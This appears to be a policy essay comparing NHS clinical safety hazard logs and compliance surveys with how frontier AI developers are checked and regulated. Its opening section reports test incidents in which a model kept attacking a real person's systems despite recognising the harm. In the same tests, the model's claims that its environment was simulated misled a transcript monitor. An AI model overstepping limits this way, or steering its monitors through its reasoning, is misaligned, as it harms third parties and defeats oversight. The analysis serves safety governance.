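### When a model argues its way past a control

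AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the AISI incident on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models. AISI's researchers tried to find out what would have made the model stop.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary Mythos 5 had been using to track its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. With all 16 of their additions, Mythos 5 carried on attacking in every sample. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Even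 when they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they also answered that attacking would cause real harm. A developer therefore cannot cite a model's correct answers about right and wrong as evidence that it will stay within a limit during a long task. A hazard log would need separate evidence for the model's answers and for its behaviour.

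Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A team that had listed this monitor in its hazard log as a working control would have been relying on a control that the hazard, the model's biased reasoning, could make ineffective.

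A hazard log could not have revealed that weakness before somebody ran the test, or stopped a model that was already attacking. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A live monitor could have ended them early, and Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch this behaviour. The log would show whether anyone had checked that such a monitor was running, and on which tests.

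The same hazard arises again with each new model. When Anthropic recreated the package incident in a simulation, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without sending it to the institute (AISI), the first time it had done so. AISI had paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests at the time, but it included Mythos 5.1 in its October experiments, where the model also attacked after recognising the harm.

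Retesting may also become less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it suspected it was in a simulation too often for them to trust the results. A developer in that position should mark the likelihood as unknown and keep the test network sealed, however well the new model appears to behave.

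## Checking compliance and enforcing it

A hospital can let its hazard log go out of date, or never start one, without anyone outside the hospital noticing. Clough, of the safety officers' council, told Digital Health that "there is no regulator for software in the NHS". In 2021 Sujan and Habli wrote that the NHS enforced DCB0129 and DCB0160 only for systems that connect directly to its national infrastructure. Nobody knew how many other systems complied until Oskrochi and colleagues asked the organisations that use them.

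### What the 2025 survey found

The researchers sent their freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in February and March 2025. They asked how many health IT systems each organisation used, and how many of those had a safety case report from the manufacturer, the organisation itself, or both. By June, they had replies from 204 organisations. The 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 systems between them. A product that 50 trusts use counts 50 times, because each trust needs its own safety case for it.

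| Safety case reports held | Systems | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| The manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| The organisation's own only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions, so each row has a different total. The paper also attributes the same 9,292 systems to 147 organisations in one place and 151 in another. This is probably because four care boards said they used no systems, and an organisation with no systems has no compliance rate.

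The organisations that answered every question reported 5,982 systems with no documented assurance. The figure of more than 10,000 in news reports is an extrapolation, based on the researchers' assumption that the remaining systems were similar.

The researchers also calculated a rate for each organisation. In the median organisation, 25.6% of systems had both reports, compared with 17.3% of all systems together. Trusts with many systems tend to pull the national figure down, as two of the replies show. James Paget University Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Request* lists 352 systems, of which 18 (5%) had both reports. Central London Community Healthcare's *FOI/25/360* (2025) lists 48 systems, of which 32 (67%) had both. The average of the two rates is 36%, but only 50 of the 400 systems (12.5%) had both reports.

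Thirteen organisations (eight care boards and five trusts), which had up to 50 systems each, said that every system they used had both reports. The researchers take this as proof that full compliance is achievable, at least for organisations with 50 systems or fewer, which are the majority. The proof is weaker than it seems, because an organisation can more easily report full compliance if it counts only its most important systems.

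According to BMJ Group, the 2026 follow-up covers 14,848 systems and 211 replies. That is 101 more systems and seven more replies than in the original paper, most likely because some replies arrived late. The main results are still 70% with no documents and 17% with both reports.

### How far to trust the figures

Trusts reported between three and 1,115 systems, a range too wide for differences in trust size to explain. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025) gives a total of 30, less than a tenth of the James Paget figure, although Doncaster and Bassetlaw is the bigger trust. The trust held no validated data on how many of the 30 had safety cases. Another organisation told the researchers that it counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) as health IT.

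The request used a broad definition. It quoted the standards, which cover any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, and added that the product could be clerical. NHS guidance published later says the standards apply to tools that influence, support or manage care in real time or near real time. A system for ordering office supplies meets the request's definition but not the guidance's. The researchers reply that the standards themselves contain no such limit.

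This could well have inflated the headline figure, but probably not enough to reverse the finding. If half of the undocumented systems were clerical tools that the guidance doesn't cover, the share without documents would fall from 70% to about 54%. It would fall to 10% only if the guidance didn't cover about 95% of the undocumented systems. Trusts that counted too few systems would have lowered the figure.

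Safety work may have been done even when the document is missing. Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, suggests that many manufacturers have written safety cases that hospitals never asked for or did not keep. One organisation's comments support this, as it expected suppliers to provide the reports but did not record whether they had. But this is a poor excuse when hospitals lack their own safety cases, because a hospital should know whether it has written one. The researchers estimate that 78% of systems had no hospital safety case.

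The survey may also overstate compliance, because it counted documents without assessing their quality. The researchers know of safety cases that would count as compliant even though they were barely altered templates, had not been updated after the system changed, or had been copied whole from another organisation.

A quarter of the organisations gave no figures (35 did not reply and 25 replied without numbers). Their compliance is probably worse than average, because an organisation with a complete, well-kept list of its safety cases could have answered in an afternoon. The researchers, however, thought the missing figures were unlikely to bias the results, because the law obliges public bodies to answer.

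Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services, and so does their critic, Pavard. These interests matter more for each side's recommendations than for the numbers, which came from the NHS organisations. The researchers withheld the full dataset because it could damage those organisations' reputations, but many trusts publish their replies to freedom of information requests, so a sceptic could rebuild much of the dataset from those.

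The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but there is good evidence that most systems in most trusts lack the documents the standards require. Ben Jeeves, who chaired the safety officers' council, called the results "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

### Do old systems need a safety case?

Many of these systems are old, and some hospitals decided not to go back and assess them. One hospital told the researchers that it had begun its clinical safety process only in 2022 and applied it to new systems and upgrades. The safety officers' council calls the backlog "legacy debt". It argued in an October 2024 advisory statement that "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower" where an old system has run for years without trouble. Jeeves told Digital Health that many organisations were unlikely ever to have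 a safety case for every system. He suggested giving each system a rough risk score and writing safety cases only for those that stood out.

Engineers call the argument behind this "proven in use". Safehand's *SCCI 0160 assessing existing products* (2017) explains that the term applies when people understand a system so well that further analysis would probably teach them little. Staff know its quirks, and the supplier has fixed the worst faults. The standards also allow an organisation to match its effort to the risk.

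Oskrochi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how risky the old systems are, and that some faults stay hidden for years. Besides the QRISK2 and breast screening errors, they cite Horizon, the Post Office accounting software whose faults contributed to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran post offices. It took 20 years for the truth to come out. They also cite an American patient record system that sent some clinicians' orders to the wrong place, with at least 149 cases of patient harm. That system was new, so it is weak evidence about old ones. The other examples show that a serious fault can persist through years of use, but the researchers chose them because they went wrong, so the examples cannot show how often this happens.

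A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that a system is safe when staff seldom attribute harm to the software. Suppose an old system seriously harms one patient a year, and staff trace one such case in 20 to the system. The hospital would have a 60% chance of going ten years without a report.

The old system may also have changed since staff came to trust it. The researchers think it very unlikely that any system installed since 2012 has never been updated, and each significant update should have prompted a review. Safehand's *When systems change but safety gets left behind* (2026) mainly argues that the danger comes from unassessed changes and has little to do with age. It compares a system changed in this way to an aircraft that has flown for years without inspections while faults went unrecorded.

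Jeeves later sounded more worried than the council had in its statement. Dawson, Jeeves and Mullen write in *How yesterday's systems are causing today's clinical safety issues* that old systems pose "increasing risks". Suppliers stop supporting them, and sometimes only one person still knows how a system works. Many organisations have no list of their old systems. The two positions are compatible if a system is fairly safe while it stays the same and experienced staff remain, but becomes more dangerous as the system changes or those staff leave.

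Pavard regards writing safety cases for old systems as a bureaucratic exercise, partly because hospitals may soon replace many of them. He is probably right about a stable system with a year left to run. For the rest, Jeeves's rough scoring seems the best use of scarce officers, provided the hospital first lists all its systems and has evidence for any claim that a system is proven in use. That evidence should include a record of changes since installation and a search of patient incidents that staff did not attribute to software. Frontier developers could seldom claim that a model is proven in use, because they replace their models within months.

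### A duty to "have regard"

The legal duty has been weak from the start. Under the *Health and Social Care Act 2012*, care organisations had to "have regard to" information standards, which include DCB0129 and DCB0160. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that an organisation did not have to comply if it could justify its decision. A trust that had read DCB0160 and had good reasons not to follow it could therefore have been acting lawfully, though this would have been harder to argue if it had never considered the standard.

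Parliament has since strengthened the law twice. The *Health and Care Act 2022* replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", with effect from 7 July 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the duty to suppliers from 5 February 2026. *Health and adult social care services*, the relevant part of the 2012 act, now defines a supplier broadly enough to include one that gives its software away.

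Neither change applies to the two safety standards yet. NHS England's *Information standards* says the stronger duty covers only standards published under the amended law, and the current versions date from 2018. NHS England expects future versions to use the new powers, but it still has to report on its consultation and redraft the standards.

| Organisation | Duty under the 2018 versions | Duty if revised versions use the new powers | Possible sanctions |
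|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trust | Have regard | Comply | Action under the trust's licence to provide care |
| Private care provider | Have regard, for publicly funded care | Comply | A fine, if regulations allow it |
| Software supplier | None directly under this law | Comply | A formal notice, then a public statement |

Most of the organisations in the survey are exempt from the fines. *Enforcement of duties against private providers*, a section of the 2022 act, allows financial penalties only for a person "other than a public body". The exemption is understandable because a fine on a trust would take money from its patients. A trust's licence already requires it to comply with mandatory standards, but a regulator is unlikely to threaten a whole hospital's licence over one missing safety case.

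The health secretary can use a notice to ask a supplier for evidence and give it at least 28 days to comply. The health secretary can also publish a statement that a supplier appears to be in breach, after giving it a chance to respond. Hospitals read such statements before they buy, so a statement could hurt a small supplier more than a modest fine would. A dominant supplier of patient record systems might worry less, because a hospital would need years to replace its system.

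The law also allows a national accreditation scheme for health software. Such a scheme could spare trusts much of the repeated work on the manufacturer's safety case, if the people running it examined the safety case's argument instead of only checking that a report existed.

The government expects stronger duties to raise compliance only modestly. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health and Care Act (HCA) 2022 Section 95 Open Information Standards* (2025) states that, without binding standards, officials were "unable to monitor and enforce compliance". It reports that 42% of the care providers sampled, and 56% of IT suppliers, met a set of core information standards. These standards mostly cover data exchange, so the figures do not measure clinical safety. The new law was expected to add 14% to compliance, compared with 5% for guidance alone. Even if these figures are percentage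 points, little more than half of providers would comply under the new law.

### Who could do the checking

In their 2026 follow-up, Roy-Highley and colleagues say the Care Quality Commission should enforce the standards. The Commission already registers and inspects care providers in England, so it would not have to build relationships with hundreds of organisations from scratch. NHS England judges how well organisations perform using the NHS Oversight Framework, and the researchers also want compliance to count towards the framework's safety ratings, which trust executives watch closely.

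The Commission may not be ready for the work. In a parliamentary debate in April 2025, the Conservative spokesperson asked whether it had the capacity to deal with compliance (Hansard, *Draft Health and Social Care Information Standards (Procedure) Regulations 2025*). Karin Smyth, the minister, acknowledged its recent difficulties and pointed to its new leadership, but gave no estimate of its capacity. The Commission inspects care providers, so another body would have to check the manufacturers.

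The Commission, or another body, could check hospitals without reading every safety case. It could require each trust to publish a yearly list of its systems, showing which had safety cases and the date of each one's last review. Inspectors could then pick ten systems at random and ask for the documents. If a quarter of the trust's systems had no safety case, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. The inspectors could read two or three of the safety cases closely and visit a ward to see whether the controls existed. The 2012 act, as amended, lets the health secretary demand documents to monitor compliance, so the government would not need a new law for the paperwork.

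Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report that lists five conditions for a successful safety case regime:

- an established way of managing risk
- a legal requirement to make the case to a regulator
- a competent and independent regulator
- involvement of the workforce
- a general duty of care on the operator.

The NHS standards set out how to manage risk, and clinicians are closely involved. But hospitals do not have to present their safety cases to a regulator, and no regulator is responsible for challenging them. The low compliance is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that hazard logs or safety cases would fail if a regulator read them.

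### Does compliance prevent harm?

No published study seems to compare harm to patients in organisations that follow the standards with harm in those that don't, although the NHS has had since 2009 to make the comparison. Pavard rightly calls non-compliance "a data point, not a diagnosis", meaning that somebody still has to find out whether it harms anyone. He adds that clinicians who write duplicate safety documents have less time to treat patients. Oskrochi and colleagues answer, also rightly, that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

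Digital Health cites a 2024 BBC investigation that found 126 cases of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 trusts, including three deaths. But the article does not report whether the systems involved had safety cases, so the figures cannot show whether safety cases reduce harm.

Comparing trusts' incident reports could give the wrong answer about which is safer. Suppose software harms 50 patients at a trust that follows the standards and 100 at a trust that ignores them. The first trust has taught its staff to recognise software problems, so they report 40% of the cases, or 20. Staff at the second report 10%, or 10. The safer trust would appear twice as dangerous.

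Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the software directly. HSSIB has described a national programme that checks whether trusts' prescribing systems catch dangerous prescriptions. Researchers could compare the scores of trusts that have a good, current safety case with those of trusts that use the same product without one. Well-run trusts might both write better safety cases and score higher for other reasons, so a rise in a trust's score after it wrote its safety case would be stronger evidence. This would cover only one kind of software, but it would be far better evidence than the NHS has now.

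The NHS record can show that compliance with a written duty is low when nobody checks, but not that imposing the same duties on AI developers would prevent harm.

### Enforcing the rules for frontier AI

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through independent experts. It can tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of California's law.

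These powers are only four months old, so there is no record of how firmly the AI Office will use them. But on paper they meet more of the Australian report's conditions than the NHS regime does. Developers that have signed the code of practice must send the AI Office their safety arguments, which it has the power to test. Its competence will depend on whether it can hire people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do.

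In California, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promises 12 rounds of tests a year and carries out ten is in breach, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and carries out two may not be. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, adds a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

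ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. It says the three leading developers have all retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. NHS organisations also set their own limits on risk, but they cannot change the DCB0160 standard.

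The US government has shown that it can act without a specific law. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. The administration acted much faster than the NHS ever has over a missing safety case. But because it has not published its test, developers cannot prepare for it and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies alike. ARI wants published rules for when the government may restrict or pause a release.

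### Audits and scores

Outside organisations already check some of the developers' work, mostly by invitation. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report and the UK AI Security Institute's tests both gave outsiders more evidence than a published document alone. However, a developer can usually decline, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute. A hospital that could choose which systems inspectors saw would probably leave out its worst, and a developer could do the same.

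Other researchers score the frameworks from published documents. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices of the others would have scored 52%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, no company received better than a C+.

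Such scores make vague promises easy to compare and may embarrass a company into improving. Unlike the NHS survey, which only counted safety cases, they are based on a close reading of the frameworks. But the people who score frameworks usually cannot see whether anyone follows them, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework and changing nothing else.

ARI therefore wants independent assurance, in which someone outside the company checks that it meets the standards, that particular systems are safe and that its general practices are sound. It thinks the government will have to do this at first because no private market exists yet. Approved private firms could take over gradually, with the government keeping the power to step in. A private auditor whose client can replace it is under pressure to please that client, much like the outside safety officer whose contract may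 end next month. The regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a levy.

### Amodei's plan and the federal proposals

Each of the three leading developers has published a proposal for federal legislation. The most interventionist is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

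The evaluators inside the companies would address a gap that the NHS has never closed. They could check a hazard log on any working day, ask why somebody had closed an entry, and watch staff try to stop an agent. They could also see unreleased models that a company uses internally. The waiting period would give them time to finish their work before the company relied on the model for its research.

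Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford compliance staff more easily than a new company could. Applying the rules only to the largest developers would address much of this concern. ARI argues that developers should contribute their expertise but the government must set the standards. That is a good test for any company's proposal, including this one, because how the rules define an adequate risk assessment will matter more than who first suggested requiring it.

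ARI also wants to limit how far a federal law could override state laws. A weak federal law that overrode California's would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Developers can fairly reply that several sets of reporting rules waste the time of the same few safety staff, much as NHS suppliers complain that every trust asks for documents in a different format.

### Are a few developers easier to check than hundreds of trusts?

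There are clearly few enough frontier developers for a regulator to check them all. English trusts would need roughly 20,000 safety cases to cover all their systems. If an inspector could review one in two days, about 180 inspectors would need a year to review them all once. The same number of inspectors would allow 18 for each of ten frontier developers. A regulator could know every frontier developer's safety officer by name, and wouldn't need to send out requests to find out how many systems existed.

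Each check of a frontier AI developer would be much harder, however. An inspector can learn what a good prescribing safety case looks like by reading 50 of them and noticing which trusts are unusual. With only five or ten developers, all of them could share a dangerous practice, and comparing them would not reveal it. The people best able to judge frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, which pay far more than governments do. Inspectors who hope to join one of those companies may be reluctant to upset it.

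The regulator would also find it harder to use its most serious powers. If one small supplier loses its NHS customers, hospitals can buy from another. But a government may depend on a frontier developer for its own cyber defence and fear falling behind a foreign rival, so it will be tempted to accept assurances it should have tested. Penalties that increase in steps would help, because a regulator that can only ignore a breach or ban a model will usually ignore the breach.

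Even so, having fewer developers to check is an advantage. The NHS survey found basic failures, such as missing lists and documents. A few inspectors could check every frontier developer for these within weeks, then spend their time on the harder question of whether the safety arguments are right.

### Who should see the logs

Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database, preferably public, of manufacturers' safety case reports, and a way for trusts to share their own assessments and warn each other about incidents. This would suit most health software, but publishing a full hazard log for a frontier model would be riskier, because an entry about a weak safeguard may explain how to get past it.

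The regulator and its inspectors should see the whole hazard log, including closed entries and the names of the people who closed them. Organisations that test a model without its usual safeguards need to know at once about hazards that could arise in their tests, even if the cause is still uncertain. Deployers need the entries for hazards whose controls they have to carry out. The public could see a shorter version that lists each hazard's number, status and last review date with a plain description, along with the number of entries the company has withheld. The regulator should check the reasons for withholding entries, because a company could claim that an entry is dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing.

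Who might read a safety document also affects what people write in it. In the study of safety cases for clinical pathways, some hospital leaders worried that a journalist might obtain a document that frankly described the problems. AI staff who expect a regulator to fine the company for every serious entry will write fewer of them. The regulator should therefore penalise companies for false entries, missing entries and hazards left open without good reason, but not for alarming hazards that they record promptly and act on.
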